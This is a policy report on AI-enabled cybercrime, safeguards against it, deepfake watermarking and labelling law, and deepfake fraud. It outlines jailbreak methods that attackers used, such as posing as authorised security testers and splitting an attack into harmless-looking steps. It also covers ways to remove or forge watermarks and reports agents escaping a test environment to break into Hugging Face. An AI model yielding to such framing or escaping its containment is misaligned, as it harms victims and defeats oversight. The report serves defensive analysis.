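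Critics complained most that the report lacked indicators of compromise, which are technical traces, such as the addresses of the attackers' servers, that let other organisations check whether the same group has attacked them. Klein told CyberScoop that Anthropic had shared these privately. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, went further and told a US senator worried by the report that he was being "played by people who want regulatory capture", according to The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*. Meta had its own interest, since it published open-weight models that new rules might have restricted. In its account, Anthropic advertised its product's abilities but also admitted that the product's safeguards had failed. The missing traces made the report much less useful to defenders, but they are a weaker reason to doubt that the campaign took place.

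### Threat reports from 2026

Anthropic's 2026 report addresses some of this criticism by publishing technical traces for several cases. It also describes attacks that make the 2025 espionage campaign look less exceptional. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group known for stealing data, copied login tokens from more than 40 companies in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. A French-speaking activist targeted 42 organisations connected with European politics, broke into at least 14 and put the stolen records in a database where anyone could look up a political movement's supporters by name. A Russian espionage group used AI agents to check whether security products detected its malware and to rebuild the malware until it went undetected.

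Another group targeted about fifty organisations, and two of its members were undergraduates at a Chinese university. One of the group's automated workflows produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month.

Google has reported the same trend. *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (Townsend, 2026) covers its September findings. The November edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes attackers moving from basic prompts to groups of agents that work on their own. Europol had warned in its *EU Serious and Organised Crime Threat Assessment* (2025) that AI was increasing the speed and reach of organised crime. All of these sources rely on selected cases or expert judgement, and a company can report only the misuse it detects.

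### How much crime AI has added

In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned between March 2025 and March 2026, and scored each on how worrying its use of AI was. The share with a score of medium or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. About 69% of the accounts used Claude to develop tools such as malicious software, while only 6.5% used it to move from one computer to another inside a victim's network. The researchers chose accounts they had enough detail about, and they accept that better detection may explain part of the rise. Their score doesn't measure whether an attack succeeded.

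By mid-November 2026, organisations had recorded more than 100,000 software flaws that year, over twice the total for 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (November 2026). The security company VulnCheck credits most of the increase to AI, but the share that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%. Even at a steady share, the number of exploited flaws would have roughly doubled, from fewer than 700 in 2025 to about 1,400 in 2026. However, much of the increase in recorded flaws reflects defenders' work, since researchers report flaws so that someone will repair them.

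Official loss figures don't show how much criminals would have stolen without AI. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center put reported losses for 2024 at $16.6 billion and sorted them by type of crime, such as investment fraud. A separate category for AI would be hard to fill accurately, because victims seldom know whether a model wrote the email that fooled them.

The evidence that AI makes attackers faster is therefore much stronger than any estimate of the extra harm. Legislators can reasonably act on that evidence, but they should be wary of precise figures for the cost of AI-enabled crime.

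### Refusal training and the dual-use problem

Refusal training stops people who ask directly and give up when the model refuses. Murray asked Claude Code for a hacking program and got a blunt refusal.

More determined criminals use jailbreaks, and the jailbreaks in these cases were fairly simple. The attackers in both of Anthropic's 2025 cases claimed to be authorised security testers. The espionage group also split its attack into small tasks that each looked legitimate. Russian-speaking operators couldn't get malicious software directly from ChatGPT, so they asked it for coding help one step at a time, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Bans Accounts Tied To China, Russia, North Korea*.

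Attackers can pose as security testers because real testers make the same requests. Someone who asks a model to find weaknesses in a payroll program may work for the company that wrote it or may want to rob its customers, and both could send identical text. If the model refuses both, the thief may switch to a model with weaker safeguards, while the tester, whose employer allows only approved products, gets no help. If the model helps both, the developer has to tell them apart by something other than the wording.

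Few defenders need working ransomware or a tool for copying thousands of strangers' files, so Anthropic automatically blocks requests for them on its most capable models, Guru and colleagues report. A law could reasonably require such blocking, but a law against helping anyone find software flaws would also stop much of the work of fixing them.

### Monitoring and account bans

A provider can learn more from a series of requests than from one. Asking how to test a password is ordinary, but using one account to test thousands of passwords against 30 organisations is unusual. The espionage campaign got past Claude's refusals, but its sustained activity eventually triggered Anthropic's detection systems. Anthropic then spent ten days mapping the operation and banning accounts as it found them.

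Banned users can come back. Google describes automated systems that register new accounts, use up their free trials and move on. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) adds that attackers may use different companies' models at different points in an operation, so each company sees only part of it. Companies can help each other by sharing warning signs, and legislators can make this easier by stating what companies may share without breaking privacy or competition law.

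Stolen API keys are harder to deal with. An API key is a code that lets a company's software use a model and charges the use to that company. The French-speaking activist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys, switching between them so that the traffic blended in with the owners'. If one had belonged to the housing assistant's provider, automatically banning that key would have shut down the assistant, and the activist would have moved to the next one. The provider should therefore have to protect its keys as carefully as its passwords, and the model's developer should warn the provider and replace a stolen key quickly.

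Monitoring also reduces privacy, because the developer's systems have to examine what customers send. For the housing office, that includes medical letters. A rule that requires monitoring should limit who may read flagged material and how long the developer keeps it. It should also give customers a quick way to appeal a mistaken ban.

### Identity checks

If a developer can't tell from the wording of a request whether it comes from a security tester or a criminal, it can check who is making the request. Under Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, defenders can apply to keep using its models for security work that the company would otherwise restrict. Banks already check their customers' identities in a similar way.

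Criminals can get around these checks. One Russian-speaking group described in Anthropic's 2026 report used an automated system to get fake accounts through identity verification at financial exchanges and marketplaces. The group also sent victims to imitation verification sites, where it took over their verified sessions after they completed a genuine check.

A true identity doesn't prove good intentions either. One of the Chinese undergraduates had been an intern at a security company and might well have passed a check on professional background. Another attacker, who had broken into and extorted two companies, claimed to have collected rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting flaws to them.

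Identity checks work better when combined with checks that the user has permission to test the system. Before a model tests a live website, the model's developer could ask the user to prove control of the site by placing a code on it. This wouldn't work for software that anyone can download and study at home. But it would let a small council test its own systems without a security qualification, whereas a programme open only to established professionals would exclude the council.

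### Staged access: Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Staged access means giving a powerful model to a small group before everyone else, so that defenders can use it first. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because of what it called a leap in hacking ability. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave the model to selected organisations so they could find and repair flaws in their software.

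The restriction depended on Anthropic's assessment of its own model, and a company might exaggerate a danger to advertise a product. Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). It found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but the practical gain in finding them was unclear. This difference matters for policy because better exploitation helps attackers directly, while defenders benefit mainly from learning which flaws to repair first.

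Anthropic reported 23,019 candidate flaws, according to eWeek's *EU AI Cybersecurity Plan Brings Model Evaluation Into Enterprise Risk Planning* (2026), but far fewer repairs followed. A critical review by VulnCheck, covered in Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (November 2026), found that by November Anthropic's public ledger listed 217 flaws as fixed and another 4,866 as reported to the software's maintainers. About 4% of the flaws in those two groups were therefore marked as fixed. The count may miss unrecorded repairs, and some reports may turn out to be wrong or trivial. But someone has to check each report, write a repair that doesn't break anything else and get users to install it, and the model sped up that work much less than it sped up finding flaws.

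The delay matters because the head start is temporary. If other developers followed Epoch AI's trend, they would have matched Mythos Preview's exploitation ability by about November 2026, when the ledger listed 217 repairs. Anthropic itself released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public on 9 June, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

The restrictions appear to have helped somewhat. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable or Mythos models in the cases up to August, although people skilled enough to get past the safeguards may also have escaped notice. The Russian-speaking group that defeated identity checks also attacked about thirty AI companies in four days, with the stated goal of gaining access to an unreleased Claude model. It failed, but the attempt shows why a staged release has to cover the security of every organisation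 that gets early access.

A private company chose who got the first chance to defend themselves. Public rules could require it to publish its criteria and to include the maintainers of small programs that many public services depend on. They could also require funding for repairs, since a volunteer who receives 200 reports in a week needs help with repairs more than further reports. The European Commission's July 2026 action plan includes a blueprint for secure access and a testing platform for sectors such as health and public administration, eWeek reports. The plan creates no new legal duties.

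### Criminal penalties

Breaking into a computer and extorting money are already crimes in most countries, whatever tools the criminal uses. A separate offence for committing these crimes with AI would add little, because prosecutors would also have to prove that the criminal used AI, and the victim's loss would be the same whether or not they did.

The law on hacking tools is a useful precedent for generative AI. The Council of Europe's Convention on Cybercrime, agreed in 2001, requires its members to criminalise making or selling programs designed mainly for computer crime, if the maker or seller intends them to be used for a crime. It exempts authorised testing. A country that applies the same test of intent to AI can prosecute someone who sells a model tuned for extortion without threatening researchers who study such models.

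Prosecutors also have to identify the criminal. Anthropic says investigators can no longer judge who is behind an operation by how sophisticated it is. But many criminals are still careless. One ShinyHunters affiliate ran an elaborate password-harvesting operation but exposed the address of the server running it.

### Whether defenders need AI that attacks

Zhuo and colleagues argue that restrictions on models won't be enough, because capable attackers can run their own models. Defenders also need to know which of a system's flaws an attacker could actually use, and in what order, so they can decide what to repair first. The surest way to find out is to attack a copy of the system. If criminals can use AI agents to attack thousands of systems at once, human testers can't keep up. Zhuo and colleagues therefore want developers to train agents specifically for hacking.

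One proposal is to keep the strongest agents inside cyber ranges, which are isolated copies of real networks, and log everything the agents do. Organisations would use the findings to make repairs, develop tests and build less dangerous agents that only defend, which they could release widely. Some object that criminals may not adopt unreliable AI, but the proposal's supporters reply that earlier criminal tools were also unreliable and still made money. The cases from 2026 support that reply.

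Proponents of training AI agents for hacking argue that access controls fail because models leak or other people build equivalents. The same objection applies to their own proposal, since an agent trained for hacking could leak as well. Isolation can also fail, as it did in July 2026 when OpenAI's agents left a test environment and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. Criminals already use agents that can hack. Several groups in Anthropic's 2026 report ran their attacks with PentAGI, a publicly available framework of agents for security testing.

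Zhuo and colleagues are probably right that defenders need such agents, since a ban would restrain only people who obey it, but Glasswing suggests a limit on how many they need. If maintainers repair one reported flaw in twenty, a stronger attacking agent mostly adds to the backlog of repairs, and each report of an unrepaired flaw could leak. A government that pays for offensive agents should pay for repairs at the same time, and could make wider access to the agents depend on how quickly maintainers fix the reported flaws.

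### When criminals use open-weight models

Almost none of these measures works on an open-weight model that a criminal runs privately. The BadLlama experiment showed that removing the safety training is cheap, and there is no account to ban and no company monitoring the requests.

Safeguards on commercial models are still worth having. Criminals go to great trouble to steal API keys, which suggests they find these models better or more convenient. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) notes that China's strategy for covert online operations emphasises locally run Chinese open-weight models, yet the operators OpenAI caught were using ChatGPT. The best open-weight models are some months behind the best commercial ones, so restrictions can delay criminals' access to a new ability by about that long.

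Large models also need expensive hardware, which many criminals would have to rent. A government could require companies that rent out large amounts of computing power to know who their customers are and to act on credible reports of crime. That wouldn't stop someone running a smaller model on a home computer, or a group using stolen machines.

Potential victims have to provide the remaining protection themselves. The daily work of security is much the same whichever model an attacker uses, and many organisations neglect it. For the housing office, it means a second login step that a stolen password can't satisfy, security updates within days, backups that an intruder can't reach, and a limit on how many files one account can copy in an hour. The copying limit is especially useful against an AI agent that can search a whole network overnight.

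Regulators can require this work without naming a particular AI model. In July 2026 the European Central Bank told the large banks it supervises to submit plans for AI-related cyber threats by 31 October. The plans had to cover budgets, staff and how the banks would handle software flaws, and each board had to consider whether its bank could install fixes faster. A city council could set the same requirement for its departments, but it would have to fund the work, because a housing office with one technician can't install a year's worth of updates in a few days.

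## Marking and detecting AI-made images, audio and video

To decide whether an applicant's video of a flooded kitchen is real, a caseworker needs evidence of where the video came from, which ordinary security measures don't provide. The developer of an AI tool can hide a watermark in everything the tool produces, and a camera or editing program can attach a provenance record of how it made the file. If a file has neither, a forensic detector can look for traces of AI generation.

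### Watermarks

A watermark is a pattern that software can recognise but people can't see or hear. Google's SynthID adds one to each AI-made image after the image is finished. One neural network, the encoder, slightly changes the pixels. A matching network, the decoder, can later examine any image and score how strongly the pattern appears to be present. Google counts an image as marked if its score is above a threshold that Google sets. A lower threshold catches more marked images but raises more false alarms. The pattern can also carry a short code, for instance to identify the model.

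Because the pattern is in the picture itself, it can survive changes that would strip a label from the file. In *SynthID-Image* (2025), Gowal, Bunel and colleagues tested a version of the watermark on 10,000 photographs after 30 common alterations, including compression, added noise and geometric changes. At a false-alarm rate of about 0.1%, the decoder recognised 99.98% of the marked images, compared with 66% to 91% for seven rival watermarks. When alterations were combined at their harshest settings, SynthID's rate was still 98%. However, the researchers work for Google DeepMind and chose the alterations themselves. *Beyond Generation* (2026) cites other research in which basic changes weakened SynthID's signal.

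Deliberate removal is a much harder test. *MarkNull* (2026) reports that, in a test on 20 images, SynthID withstood a simpler attack but failed against more advanced ones. Twenty images are too few to give a reliable failure rate, but Gowal and colleagues consider perfect security impossible and aim only to make attacks difficult and expensive.

An attacker can also try to forge a watermark by copying it onto a genuine photograph, which would then appear to be AI-made. A public detector makes both removal and forgery easier, because attackers can keep altering a file until the detector returns the result they want. Microsoft's *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026) therefore recommends safeguards such as multiple watermarks before a company makes its detector public.

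Audio watermarks have done worse in tests. For *SoK* (2025), Wen, Innuganti and colleagues tested nine audio watermarks against 22 kinds of alteration, including playing a recording aloud and recording it again, and none survived all 22. Cropping can also remove the part of the speech that holds the mark, as *Feature-Aligned Speech Watermarking for Robustness to Reconstruction Distortions* (2026) points out.

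A watermark's high detection rate can mislead buyers who don't also see how often its detector flags unmarked content. In tests for *Latent Audio Watermarking for Robustness to Neural Codec Resynthesis* (2026), added white noise cut detection from 100% to 52% for one watermark and to 6.6% for another. Detection was 99.7% for the paper's own watermark, DeltaMark, but its detector also flagged 15.1% of unmarked recordings with the same noise.

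### Provenance records

The main standard for provenance records comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which Microsoft co-founded. A camera or program that supports the standard records how it made or edited the file, computes a hash of the content and signs the record with a secret key. The viewer's software checks the signature and recomputes the hash. If the signature is valid and the hashes match, nobody has changed the file since it was signed.

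Cropping or compressing the file in an ordinary program changes the content, so the hash no longer matches. A program that supports C2PA can add the edit to the record and sign the new version. A screenshot or re-recording creates a new file without the record, and some platforms discard records during upload, according to Creatives Unite's *Roadmap to August*. Someone who wants to remove the record can do so just as easily.

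Forging a record is harder because the forger needs a trusted signing key or a device that will sign something false. In September 2025 Nikon revoked its cameras' signing certificates after a photographer showed one model would sign a picture it had not taken. Young and colleagues conclude that records from offline cameras can't give high confidence unless the camera protects its key in secure hardware. Even a valid record doesn't prove a picture is truthful, because a photographer can stage a scene.

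An accurate record can also mislead. Redmondmag's *No Foolproof Method Exists for Detecting AI Generated Media* (2026) describes an example from the Microsoft study in which an attacker makes a small AI edit to a genuine photograph and attaches a record that correctly says AI was used. Viewers may then dismiss the whole photograph as fake. Microsoft's researchers call this a reversal attack and suggest that verification tools show which part of the photograph was edited.

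They also recommend combining records with watermarks, because if a platform strips the record, a watermark can still lead the viewer's software to a copy stored elsewhere. The Decoder reports that the researchers modelled 60 combinations of records, watermarks and fingerprints (codes for matching similar files), and only 20 gave high-confidence results. The researchers would show the public only those results and leave weaker signals to forensic investigators.

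### Forensic detectors

A forensic detector is a classifier trained on real and fake recordings. It may respond to blurred edges around a swapped face, speech that doesn't fit the lips, or statistical patterns in the pixels. It needs no cooperation from the person who made the fake, so it is the only one of these techniques that could work against a careful deceiver.

Detectors rely on traces that are often faint. Compression and re-recording destroy fine detail, and cropping can remove the part of the picture that revealed the fake. An attacker can also create adversarial examples, which are files altered so that the detector classifies a fake as real or a real video as fake. Developers have to keep retraining detectors because new AI tools leave different traces.

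Chandra, Murtfeldt and colleagues (2025) tested deepfake detectors on *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, their collection of fakes that circulated online in 2024. Open-source detectors' scores on a standard accuracy measure were 50% lower for video, 48% lower for audio and 45% lower for images than on older test collections. Commercial detectors did better but didn't reach the accuracy the researchers estimated for human forensic analysts. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) makes forensic detection optional because the technique was not mature enough to meet the AI Act's requirements.

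### Why most flagged videos can be genuine

Suppose a platform checks one million videos, of which 10,000 (1%) are fake. Its detector catches 95% of the fakes and wrongly flags 5% of the real videos.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake | 9,500 | 500 | 10,000 |
| Real | 49,500 | 940,500 | 990,000 |
| Total | 59,000 | 941,000 | 1,000,000 |

Only about 16% of the flagged videos are fake. If the platform removed them all automatically, it would take down about five genuine videos for every fake. Having people check them first, at two minutes each, would take nearly 2,000 hours, or roughly a year's work for one person.

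Catching more fakes would barely improve these results. Even if the detector caught every fake, only 17% of the videos it flagged would be fake. Reducing the false-alarm rate from 5% to 0.1% would raise that share to 91%. A rule on automatic removal should therefore set a maximum false-alarm rate as well as a minimum detection rate, and give people a quick way to appeal.

A court needs a different calculation, because the videos that reach it aren't a random sample. If half of all disputed videos were fake, a flag from this detector would be right 95% of the time, but if one in ten were fake, it would be right only 68% of the time. An expert witness who testified that a flagged video was "95% likely to be fake" would be assuming, without evidence, that half of all disputed videos are fake.

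The expert can say that the detector is 19 times as likely to flag a fake as a genuine video (95% against 5%), and leave the court to weigh that with the other evidence. This ratio applies only if the error rates come from tests on similar recordings. A detector tested on clean studio video may do much worse on a clip forwarded through several messaging apps. A second detector trained on the same examples adds less than it appears to, because both may make the same mistake.

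### Marking duties in the European Union

Article 50 of the EU AI Act divides the duties between providers and deployers. A provider must mark its system's output so that software can detect it as AI-generated or manipulated. The marking must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible". A deployer that publishes a deepfake must say so by the time people first see or hear it. If a city published a realistic AI-made video of its mayor opening a housing estate, it would need a label that viewers could notice, even if the video already carried a hidden watermark.

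These duties began on 2 August 2026. The European Union gave providers of systems already on the market until 2 December to mark their output (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*), but deployers had no extra time. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

According to DLA Piper's *What the EU's new Code of Practice means for AI-generated content transparency* (2026), a deepfake needs a label if viewers might take what it shows for real, even if it doesn't show a real, identifiable person. Artistic and satirical works can use a less intrusive notice, for example in the closing credits. Providers don't have to mark output when the tool only does standard editing, but the boundary is unclear. Adjusting a photograph's colours probably counts as standard editing, while replacing the person in it doesn't.

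The Act's definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional use. Article 50 therefore does not require a teenager who makes a fake video of a classmate to label it, though other laws may apply.

The code of practice gives companies a voluntary way to show that they comply. A provider that signs the code must normally mark images, audio and video with both a signed record and a watermark. It must test both marks against ordinary changes such as cropping, compression and re-recording, and against deliberate removal and copying. It must also offer a detector, generally free of charge. The news-industry standards body IPTC (2026) considers C2PA the only technology that meets the code's requirements for signed records.

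IPTC points out that fact-checkers currently have to try each company's watermark detector in turn. Signatories have until 2 February 2027 to make their detectors work together. Wider use of one watermark would also help. *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* (Massin, 2026) names Apple, ElevenLabs, Kakao, NVIDIA and OpenAI among Google's partners in this area.

By 18 November 2026, 103 organisations, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, had signed the section for providers, according to the European Commission (2026). Its list did not include xAI or Midjourney, which both make popular image generators. Companies must obey Article 50 whether or not they sign, and signing gives them no legal presumption that they comply.

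### China, India and California

Other governments require more of platforms than the EU code does:

| Place | Makers of AI tools | Platforms | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Must add a hidden mark | The code encourages signatories that run platforms to keep records | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for older systems |
| China | Must add visible labels to realistic content and a hidden label to the file's metadata | Must check for hidden labels and tell viewers when content is, or may be, AI-made | 1 September 2025 |
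| India | Must add a prominent label and, where feasible, a permanent identifier | Large platforms must ask users to declare AI-made content and check what they declare | 20 February 2026 |
| California | Large providers must add a hidden mark and offer a visible one and a free detector | From 2027, large platforms must show provenance data and not knowingly strip it | 2 August 2026 |

China also forbids people to remove or forge labels maliciously. A provider there may supply a file without a visible label if the user requests this and accepts responsibility for labelling it, but the provider must keep a log for at least six months. India's draft rules would have required a label covering at least a tenth of the picture. The final rules require only a prominent label, which gives designers more freedom but makes compliance harder to measure.

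California's approach is the most useful for provenance records, because a record helps only if it reaches the viewer. Its law covers platforms from 2027 and requires makers of new cameras and phones to offer provenance data from 2028. In the EU, a platform can discard a C2PA record without breaching the code's commitments, even though the company that made the image was required to attach it.

### How many marks reach the viewer

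Most published measurements predate the European duties. *Missing the Mark* (Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig, 2025) examined 50 widely used image generators and found that only a minority had adequate machine-readable marking.

Platforms also failed to label most AI-made content in two tests in 2025. In October The Washington Post uploaded an AI-made video with a C2PA record to eight large platforms. Only YouTube told viewers that the video wasn't real, and it put the notice in the description, where many people wouldn't see it. The same year Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, posted more than 500 AI-made images and videos on several platforms, which labelled about 30% of them.

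These tests covered a few platforms at one point in time, and the companies may have improved since. But the results show why a regulator should test the whole route from the AI tool to the viewer's screen. An inspector could make 100 images with popular tools, post them on the main platforms and count how many marks survived and how many labels appeared.

The housing office can avoid part of the problem by asking applicants to upload original files instead of sending them through a messaging app. It should not treat a missing record as a sign of fraud, because many phones don't create one and many applicants won't know how to preserve it.

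### Whether marking helps when deceivers avoid it

The main objection to marking is that only honest people will do it. A fraudster can run an open-weight model and turn its watermark off. The code requires developers of open-source systems only to warn users in the documentation against removing provenance records.

In the earlier example, if 6,000 of the 10,000 fakes carried a watermark and the platform found them all, 4,000 fakes would remain among the other 994,000 videos. The chance that one of those videos was fake would fall from 1% to about 0.4%, so a missing watermark would be weak evidence that a video was genuine. But at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the platform would wrongly flag only about 990 real videos, far fewer than the forensic detector did. Marking can therefore catch many careless deceivers, including those who use commercial tools for convenience.

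The case for marking is stronger when someone wants to prove that a recording is genuine. A newspaper can sign its photographs so that readers can tell whether a picture circulating under its name has been altered. A city inspector can sign photographs of damp in a flat, which makes it harder for the landlord to dismiss them as AI-made. In these cases, the person who made the recording wants the mark to survive, and a deceiver would have to forge a mark, which is much harder than removing one.

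This use of marking could disadvantage people without suitable equipment. Young and colleagues warn that people may come to distrust authentic media that has no provenance record. A tenant with an old phone could then lose a dispute to a landlord with a new camera, even if both told the truth. Courts and public offices can give weight to a valid record but shouldn't draw a conclusion from its absence alone.

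### Whether labels change what viewers believe

People can see a warning label on a deepfake and still be influenced by the video. In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026), participants in three experiments watched a deepfake of someone confessing to a crime or other wrongdoing. Warnings reduced the video's influence but didn't eliminate it. Some participants who believed the warning still relied on the confession when they judged the person. Labelling a video that falsely accuses someone is therefore a poor substitute for removing it.

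Labels can also make people doubt things that are true. In *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated, even if true or human-made*, Altay and Gilardi (2024) asked nearly 5,000 people in the United States and Britain to judge news headlines. An "AI-generated" label made both true and false headlines seem less accurate, though the effect was about a third as large as that of a "false" label. The experiment used text, so the effect on video could differ.

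Provenance records have also led some people to distrust honest media. In *Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions*, Feng, Ritchie and colleagues (2023) showed 595 people social media posts with and without provenance details. The details often helped participants doubt deceptive media, but when a record was incomplete or invalid, some participants also stopped believing honest media. Platforms that break records by compressing files could lead many people to make the same mistake.

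Partial labelling may also make unlabelled fakes more convincing. In *The Implied Truth Effect*, Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) attached warnings to some false headlines, and participants rated the false headlines without warnings as more accurate than when no headlines had warnings. If AI labels have the same effect, a platform that labels only 30% of its AI-made posts could make the other 70% more believable.

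A "made with AI" label doesn't tell viewers whether they are being deceived. The standard EU icon shows only the letters "AI". The code encourages deployers to add "generated" or "modified" but doesn't require it. On a genuine photograph with a small AI edit, the icon alone could have the same effect as a reversal attack. A better label would state what the AI changed, such as "AI removed a parked car from this photograph".

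## Responding to deepfake fraud, sexual images and political deception

Fraudsters, abusers and political operators use much the same deepfake tools, but stopping them takes different rules. A label on an AI-made video is little use to an employee who has already sent the money, whereas a phone call to check the request can stop the fraud even if nobody recognises the fake. A label is also little use to a schoolgirl whose whole class has seen a fake nude picture of her. Such an image humiliates its victim even when every viewer knows it is fake, so the law has to stop people from making and spreading it. In politics, a rule that removes false videos can also remove satire and criticism, so legislators need to know how much effect the videos have before restricting them.

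### Impersonation fraud

Early in 2024 the engineering and design firm Arup lost $25.6 million after a deepfake video call deceived an employee in its Hong Kong office. The call appeared to show the firm's chief financial officer and several colleagues, but the employee was the only real person on it. A senior police officer said the fraudsters had built the impersonations from video and audio they found online (Hong Kong Free Press, 2024). The employee put aside some early suspicions and made 15 transfers (Fortune, 2024). Dezeen reported that the money went to five bank accounts and that the fraud was discovered when the employee raised the matter with headquarters.

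The FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026) was the first to count AI-related fraud separately. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) recorded 22,364 AI-related complaints in 2025. According to PPC Land, they accounted for $893 million of the $20.9 billion in reported losses, or about 4%. The AI-related figures below come from iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*, and the totals for each type of crime come from IC3.

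| Type of fraud | AI-related losses, 2025 | All reported losses, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Investment | $632 million | $8.6 billion |
| Business email compromise (posing as a manager or supplier to redirect a payment) | Over $30 million | $3 billion |
| Romance | Over $19 million | $929 million |
| Calls in a relative's cloned voice | Over $5 million | No separate total |

People aged 60 and over lost $352 million of the $893 million, according to AARP, an American organisation for older people. The FBI thinks its AI figures may be too low, but they may also include complaints that mention AI only because the swindler advertised an "AI trading" scheme. Either way, fake-boss calls account for a small part of the total. Arup alone lost almost as much as American businesses reported losing to AI-related email compromise in all of 2025.

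A call-back is the best defence against a call like Arup's. The employee hangs up, finds the manager's number in the company's own directory and rings it. This works however good the fake is, because the fraudster doesn't control the directory. It fails if the employee uses a number from the suspicious message, or if the fraudster has already changed the directory or taken over the manager's phone. The check also has to come before the payment, and Arup's employee checked with headquarters only after making the transfers.

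Two-person approval works if the second person checks the request separately. Suppose a fake call would persuade one employee in five. If two employees judged independently, it would persuade both one time in 25. But if the second employee joined the same call, the risk would stay close to one in five, because a fake that convinces one viewer will probably convince another.

At the housing office, the most likely target is the bank details held for landlords. Someone could clone a landlord's voice, call the office and ask for the rent to be paid into a new account. If the office handles 20 such changes a week and spends five minutes calling each landlord back on the number in its files, the checks take less than two hours a week. A rule for public bodies could require this check for every change of payment details and forbid managers to waive it, since a fraudster impersonating a manager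 would ask staff to skip it.

### Who pays for a fraud

In many countries, customers who authorise a payment bear the loss, even if a fraudster tricked them into making it. American law generally makes banks refund transfers a customer did not authorise, but not those the customer made after being deceived. Since October 2024 the UK's Payment Systems Regulator has required banks to refund most victims of such deception, up to £85,000 per claim. The sending and receiving banks each pay half. Charging the receiving bank is sensible, because it opened the account the fraudster used and can freeze it.

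The British scheme covers individuals, very small businesses and small charities, so it would not cover a company like Arup. A bank can also refuse to refund a customer who was grossly negligent, unless the customer was vulnerable. Some economists worry that refunds make customers careless, but customers still have good reason to be careful because they face weeks of distress and a possible refusal.

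The scheme doesn't cover payments abroad or in cryptocurrency, and the FBI recorded 181,565 complaints involving cryptocurrency in 2025. In investment fraud, the bank also gets involved late. Many victims first see the fake celebrity endorsement in an advert, and the platform that sold the advert keeps the fee. EU negotiators agreed in November 2025 to make platforms repay banks in some cases where the platform ignored a warning about fraudulent content. In September 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) asked for comments on whether to update its impersonation rule to address advertising practices that may help such scams, Newsroom America reported.

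### The Grok scandal

At the end of 2025, users of the social network X discovered that its chatbot, Grok, would edit photographs of real people, including children, to show them in bikinis or otherwise undressed, and would post the results publicly. According to Techdirt, Elon Musk, who owns the company behind Grok, xAI, joined in by asking for an image of himself in a bikini, and later warned that users who made illegal images would "suffer consequences". The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, extrapolating from a sample of 20,000.

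Users of earlier nudification apps had to find a specialised website. Grok made the same ability available on a social network with hundreds of millions of users, where victims could find the images under their own posts.

xAI first limited image editing to paying customers and then, in mid-January 2026, said it had blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothing. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. The British regulator Ofcom and the European Commission opened investigations into X, and California's attorney general ordered xAI to stop producing the images. American police have since arrested several people for using Grok to make child sexual abuse material, in some cases after X reported them. Victims are suing xAI, and xAI has sued a user.

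All of these measures came after the images had spread. Blocking a whole chatbot also cuts off people who use it lawfully, so it is a reasonable emergency step but a poor permanent rule.

### The EU ban on nudification systems

The scandal led the European Union to add two prohibitions to Article 5 of the AI Act, which lists banned practices. The amending regulation is dated 8 July 2026, and the prohibitions have applied since 2 December. One covers systems that make realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without explicit consent. The other covers child sexual abuse material.

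A provider breaks the ban if its system's purpose is to make such material, as with a nudification app. The provider of a general tool such as Grok breaks it if users can foreseeably and repeatedly get such material without significant technical modification, and the provider lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to prevent this and to correct misuse that people report.

Safeguards are reasonable if they suit the particular system. They are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood, even against foreseeable attempts to get around them. The regulation's examples include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering its output and monitoring for abuse. A company that runs its model on its own servers can do all of these, while a developer that publishes the weights can do only some. Under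 the regulation, which corrections are reasonable depends partly on how the model was released.

"Sufficiently" doesn't specify how effective the safeguards must be. Suppose a service edits a million photographs a day, one in a thousand requests is an attempt to make a fake nude of someone, and the safeguards stop 99% of those attempts. The service would still produce ten fake nudes a day. The Commission's draft guidelines, open for comment until 8 January 2027, would help most if they defined the word by a test that an inspector can repeat.

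The ban, nicknamed the "Grok amendment", doesn't cover partly nude pictures in which no intimate parts are visible, according to The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026). Many of the Grok pictures that caused the outcry showed people in bikinis, and a good number of those would probably still be lawful. The narrow wording protects swimwear try-on apps and art, but the pictures it leaves out may be just as distressing to the women shown in them.

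The ban on use applies only to deployers who set out to make such material. Like the labelling duty, it probably doesn't apply to a teenager who uses an app to make a fake nude of a classmate, so criminal law has to cover that case. A separate EU directive gives member states until June 2027 to criminalise making and publicly sharing such images, at least where serious harm is likely.

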